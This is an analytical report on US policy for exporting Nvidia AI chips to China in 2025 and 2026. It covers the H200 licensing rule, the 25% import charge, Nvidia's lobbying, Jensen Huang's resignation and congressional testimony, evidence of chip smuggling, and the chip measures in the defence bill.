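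In early December, the negotiators merging the House and Senate versions of the NDAA left out the GAIN AI Act. It had started at a disadvantage because the House version never included it, as Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* noted. Congress was still willing to be tough on China in other parts of the bill. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, described new limits on American investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors and a ban on DeepSeek's models across the Defense Department. He called the administration's approval of chip sales a "notable exception" to the trend.

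### Whether American buyers were going short

Nvidia said the bill was trying to "solve a problem that does not exist". But Huang had told investors on 27 August, "Everything's sold out. H100s sold out. H200s are sold out," and Nvidia's opponents at Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted the passage to the Senate.

Nvidia had already tried to explain the remark in a statement carried by TipRanks. The company said its cloud partners were renting out every H100 and H200 they had online, but that it had "more than enough" of both chips to fill every new order without delay. It also denied that H20 sales reduced the supply of any other product.

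Cloud providers can rent out all their chips while Nvidia still has new ones to sell. Nvidia's November figures make the claim about new orders fairly plausible, since the whole Hopper generation brought in only about $2 billion of that quarter's $51 billion in data-centre revenue. Most customers had moved on to Blackwell. Selling H20s that Nvidia had already made would also have taken no chips from American buyers. But start-ups and universities often rent their computing power, so they face a shortage when cloud providers have none left to rent. Kress told investors in November that "the clouds are sold out" and that demand continued to exceed expectations.

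Nvidia's argument is harder to make for newly produced chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that chips for China use the same scarce memory and packaging lines as chips for American customers. Its evidence of delays was mostly from 2024, when buyers waited about 12 months for Blackwell, and it named no American company in its letter that had lost chips to a Chinese one. So Nvidia was probably right about its older chips in September 2025, but wrong to suggest that American customers in general had all the computing power they wanted.

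The bill's supporters also made the good point that if there was no shortage, Nvidia could easily certify that and keep exporting. That answers the complaint about lost sales, but not Neuffer's complaint that the certification was unworkable.

### The H200 approval

Huang was in Washington on 3 December, the day he spoke at CSIS. He met Trump to discuss export controls and also saw members of Congress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*. Outside House Speaker Mike Johnson's office, he told reporters he had come to "answer questions about AI".

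Five days later Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. DW quoted him as saying that he had told President Xi Jinping, who "responded positively", and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America". Fortune (2025) noted that the approval did not cover Blackwell or its successor, Rubin. Tom's Hardware estimates that the H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20.

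In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score under 21,000 on computing power and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 is within both limits, but the B200, which scores about 36,000 on computing power, exceeds both. BIS may approve a license under the new policy but doesn't have to, and an applicant must first meet a long list of conditions.

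**Volume.** For each chip, the computing power an exporter sends to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to US customers, for example, it could send up to 200,000 to China and Macau.

The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that they will not divert manufacturing capacity from similarly or more advanced chips for American users.

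An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must check the chips' specifications in that country before export. It may test a sample from each batch.

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military users or weapons work. It must describe the buyer's physical security and customer-screening procedures, and list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that users will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed parties without permission from BIS.

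BIS said it would routinely check exporters' certifications, but the checks on buyers will still be hard to enforce because much of the information has to come from the Chinese companies. BIS also kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want H200s for data centres abroad.

The supply condition looks much like the backlog test in the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had helped defeat a month earlier.

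| | GAIN AI amendment | BIS rule of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First refusal for American buyers | At least 15 business days, after a notice of price and quantity | None |
| American supply | No existing or foreseeable backlog | No delay to American orders, allowing for normal lead times |
| Price | No better terms for foreign buyers | No condition |
| Volume | No fixed limit | 50% of computing power shipped to American customers |
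| Legal form | Statute, which only Congress can change | Regulation, which BIS can change |

Nvidia thus avoided having to advertise each sale to American buyers, and the allowance for lead times addressed one of Neuffer's main complaints. The rule's opponents lost the permanence that a statute would have provided.

### Collecting the 25%

Trump imposed the payment separately as an import tariff, in a proclamation of 14 January titled *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The BIS rule does not mention the payment, but its testing requirement forces Nvidia to bring H200s bound for China from factories in Taiwan into the United States first. Customs then charges 25% of their value. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

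The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, industry and government, and any other use that the Commerce Secretary thinks will strengthen the domestic supply chain. Among H200s, it seems to apply only to those bound for China or another foreign market.

This gave the government a published legal instrument for collecting the money, which it had lacked with the H20. But the same objections apply, and the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) added another. Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The H200 charge appears to do the reverse, since the government requires the chips to enter the country and then taxes the imports.

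The constitutional objection is also stronger than it was for the H20, because the H200s will be shipped to China from the United States. The administration's supporters can argue that the charge falls on imports, that it might apply to some chips for domestic use, and that exporters could avoid it by manufacturing in the United States. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service thought the outcome uncertain and found no court decision interpreting the ban on licence fees. Dong was much more confident that the charge was illegal. Her reading of the fee ban is persuasive, because Trump announced the payment and the permission together.

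A court may never decide whether the arrangement is legal. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences. Dong argued that rival chipmakers, cloud companies and American chip buyers could bring a case instead. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked for access to company records and did not seek to overturn the arrangement.

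### How much the lobbying did

Huang's access to Trump and Nvidia's opposition to the GAIN AI Act are well documented. Nvidia also spent roughly $3.5 million on lobbying in the first three quarters of 2025, far more than the year before, according to GMT8 Press' *AI War Escalates*. That equals about eight minutes of revenue at the rate the company reported in November. Huang's time with Trump was probably worth more to Nvidia than anything this money bought.

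The effect of the meetings can only be inferred. The GAIN AI Act was left out of the defence bill and the H200 was approved within a week of Huang's visit, which suggests that the meetings had some influence. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a reprinted Bloomberg story, called the act's exclusion a "massive lobbying win". But the same story said that the White House had also lobbied against the act, and Sacks had opposed it since September. Trump's H200 announcement followed weeks of discussion with his advisers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), so the idea predated the meeting on 3 December.

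Officials had come to argue much as Huang did. Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the agency's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He may have taken this argument from Huang, or from Sacks, who had pressed for more chip sales to China to extend American technological leadership. Nvidia did not get everything it wanted. Huang had told investors in August that bringing Blackwell to China was "a real possibility", and Trump had sounded open to a downgraded version. But key members of Trump's cabinet opposed it, and in December he left Blackwell out.

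## From licensed sales to a halt and congressional hearings, 2026

After the January rule, the US and Chinese governments could each stop an H200 sale. Washington mostly allowed the sales. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents show the administration approved very large sales to Chinese companies. But in an August 2026 filing, Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted the purchases.

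Some sales still went through. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) put Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper data-centre chips to China at $2.4 billion in its third quarter, the three months to October. Nvidia had sold about $50 million of H20s in the same quarter of 2025.

### What $2.4 billion amounts to

This was a small business for Nvidia. The $2.4 billion was equal to 4.7% of its quarterly data-centre revenue a year earlier, which was about $51 billion. If Nvidia had kept growing, the share of total revenue in the 2026 quarter would have been smaller still.

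Four such quarters would bring in $9.6 billion, or 19% of Huang's $50 billion figure, which covered all suppliers. In 2025 Nvidia had expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in a single quarter. It now sold less than a third that much, even though it offered a much better chip. The American conditions and the Chinese restrictions both held sales down, but the revenue figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

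The same sales look larger when measured in computing power. Nvidia does not publish its prices, but at an assumed $30,000 per H200, $2.4 billion a quarter would buy 80,000 chips, or 320,000 a year. The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei's entire 2026 output will provide as much computing power as 140,000 to 360,000 H200s. Sales that made up less than 5% of Nvidia's revenue could therefore have given China about as much computing power as Huawei did. This estimate is rough, and the total would be lower if some of the Hopper chips were H20s. Still, it helps explain why the sales mattered much more to Congress than to Nvidia's shareholders.

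The US government's 25% charge would have raised at most about $600 million from the quarter's sales.

### Congress from June to October

In a letter of 4 June, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invited Huang to a hearing a week later to give Nvidia's views on export controls and describe its business in China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). "I am unable to attend," Huang replied in a letter quoted in Domino Theory's *Jensen Huang Ducks Senate Hearing on AI*, and he reminded her that Nvidia had delivered the first AI supercomputer to American researchers over a decade before. He offered her a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead. Warren maintained that Nvidia's chips were serving military purposes in China, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*.

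Legislation was a bigger threat to Nvidia than an awkward hearing. In July Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored the GAIN AI Act the year before, got his new AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would write limits on exports of the most advanced AI chips to foreign adversaries into law. Two other export-control measures aimed at China went into the defence bill that month: the Chip Security Act, on tracking exported chips, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

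Nvidia responded much as it had in its 2025 campaign. At the end of September, Mills (2026) wrote in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that both companies were pressing the Trump administration to have the chip provisions removed or softened. By mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. The two versions still had to be merged, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act was dropped the year before.

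### November

Huang resigned in the second week of November over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. US officials suspect her of spying for China, though US intelligence has made no official determination. Beijing rejects the charge. American authorities were investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of export controls, and the company denies wrongdoing.

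Lawmakers and advocates quickly concluded that the affair would help the chip bills, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). On 12 November House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, as Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported. The bills predated the scandal, but it had made opposing them riskier for Nvidia and for anyone in the White House inclined to help it.

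On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on access to chips outside China. Export controls traditionally apply to the movement of goods, but a Chinese company can rent chips in another country's data centre and use them over the internet. The January rule's limits on Chinese companies' own data centres abroad did not cover renting, because a company that rents someone else's chips never applies for a licence to buy them. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), in *Congress Moves Toward Tightening Restrictions on AI Chip Sales to China*, described the November rule as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from clusters large enough to train advanced models, and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work.

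The next day Nvidia gave up the sales Huang had lobbied for. Colette Kress, the finance chief and interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. Its revenue forecast included no licensed sales there. Nvidia also announced a board committee on export compliance. Harvey Jones, the newly appointed chair, said the board recognised that national security was changing Nvidia's markets, Bloomberg reported.

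No American official had withdrawn the licences, so the decision to halt sales was Nvidia's own. The company gave up a few per cent of its revenue, from customers Beijing was already restricting, when it badly needed goodwill in Washington. The halt is therefore weak evidence that the board had come to think the sales dangerous, though it does suggest that Nvidia could do without them.

Huang returned at Trump's behest 11 days after his resignation was announced, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). His return did not restart the shipments. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the software can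 track processors for audits by the US government.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had earlier objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. That objection is hard to sustain now that Nvidia makes tracking a condition of business. Software that a customer agrees to run is admittedly easier to build than a mechanism that works against a customer who wants to defeat it, but Congress is worried about the customers who want to defeat it.

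### What Huang told Congress

On 1 December, Huang answered questions behind closed doors for more than 11 hours from members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China. Two days later, he testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee.

In his written remarks for the House, Huang again argued that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry and give Huawei an opening to develop competing products. He said the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". But he accepted that national security must set some boundaries on sales, and said that within them America was "stronger when U.S. companies compete — and win", ABC News reported.

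This was less of a retreat than it may sound, because the dispute was always about where to draw the line, and Huang's remarks conceded nothing specific on that. Hardly anyone in Congress was proposing to end all chip sales to China by law, so an argument against a total ban does not apply to a bill that stops at Blackwell. Huang had also said a year earlier that he wanted a balance between national security and the ability to compete.

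Huang dropped Huawei from his case to the Senate. The *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) keeps only the general principle that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and adds a second, that America should have the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. "Whatever the policy outcome," he wrote, Nvidia's responsibility was to comply fully. He also admitted that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics", though he had spent two years telling officials how their China policy should work.

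Banks challenged Huang on the second principle, since the purpose of the GAIN AI Act had been to put American buyers first. He said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight that bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" He reminded Huang that he had called it harmful to the United States. Huang replied that he did not recall the remark, which he had made to reporters at the Capitol in late 2025, and did not know the details of the bill. He could reasonably have said that he wanted American buyers served first but thought, as the semiconductor industry's lobby did, that Banks's certification was unworkable. He did not make that argument in Al-Eqtisadiah's account of the exchange.

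The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by saying that national security "was jeopardized" and still was. He cited reports that advanced American chips were reaching Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers were remotely using others located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", and told Nvidia to preserve every relevant document. Warren said the main questions were not about Huang's private life but about how he had raised profits by putting national security at risk, "and why our government let him do that". She accused him of lying to the public and investors, and perhaps to regulators. Both statements are in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

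Other Republicans were just as critical. Katie Britt suggested that Huang's mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety, and Pete Ricketts questioned his credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Huang said he had never given the former Megaspeed executive confidential information, had not believed she was a spy, and had received no government warning about her.

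Huang also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licences, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### The evidence on diversion

Because of Megaspeed, the hearing came to focus on diversion, the movement of chips from a permitted buyer to a forbidden country or user. Diversion is separate from the licensed sales Huang had campaigned for, and it is the issue on which his position has changed most.

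In May 2025 Huang told journalists in Taipei that there was no evidence of anyone diverting Nvidia's AI chips, and pointed out how large and heavy the systems were. In December 2026 he told Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also wrote in his statement that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling".

Warren accuses Huang of lying about how much he knew. The two statements don't prove this. He could have seen no evidence one year and accepted it the next, and the public record does not show what Nvidia's staff had reported to him by May 2025. But Huang had a strong interest in not looking too hard, since proof of widespread diversion would have weakened his case for looser rules.

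He defends the company in careful terms, saying he believes that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would do so. That claim concerns only the company's beliefs, so it would hold even if large numbers of chips had been diverted through customers Nvidia trusted. He likewise said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, had seen the recent reports, and wanted to establish the facts. A record of the checks Nvidia made on its customers and the warnings it received would settle the matter, which is presumably why Scott demanded the documents.

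The amount of diversion is also uncertain. Huang has admitted that it happens but gave no figure. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 is more than five times its lowest. Its middle estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents. To match that at the assumed price of $30,000, Nvidia would have needed about two years of licensed H200 sales at its third-quarter rate. Nash wrote that federal investigators are looking into whether companies unlawfully rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. Neither step is a finding against Nvidia.

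Smuggling seems to be a stronger argument against licensed sales than for them. If Chinese companies get the chips anyway, a licensed sale with inspections and a 25% charge may look better than an illicit one with neither. But licensed sales would replace smuggled chips only if Chinese buyers stopped wanting the Blackwell chips that no licence covers. The January rule also depends heavily on exporters to certify who their buyers are and how they will use the chips. That system looks less reliable when a chief executive says he did not suspect a customer now under investigation.

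Nvidia has responded mainly by reorganising. It has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and Huang told the Senate that the chief security officer would now report directly to him.

### The defence bill in early December

Scott endorsed the chip measures on the day of the hearing, his first public signal of support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last the negotiators needed. According to people familiar with the talks cited in Al-Eqtisadiah's report, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the final defence package with only minor changes.

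| Measure | What it would do, as reported on 4 December |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department oblige companies to track where exported advanced AI chips are, or to monitor stocks of them |
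| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, after giving allies 150 days to align their own controls |

The equipment makers won a concession. An earlier draft had banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the later version would allow it with American permission. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, a much larger share than Nvidia had at stake.

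The 18-month bar would change little for Nvidia at first, because the administration does not currently allow Blackwell sales to China. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the bar would last until at least the middle of 2028. Until then, no president could license a reduced Blackwell, as Trump had considered doing in 2025. The H200 is a generation older, so it would stay under case-by-case review, and Nvidia could in principle resume those sales. But members of Congress could contest each new licence during the 30-day window. Tracking might also put off Chinese buyers, whose government had already raised concerns about tracking in the H20.

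Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, out of China, which gives him one less reason to resist the package. But the window for blocking licences would limit his freedom to use chips in bargaining with Beijing. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that he might have to bargain with Congress. When these reports appeared on 3 and 4 December, the negotiators expected to release the final text within days, and both chambers still had to pass it.
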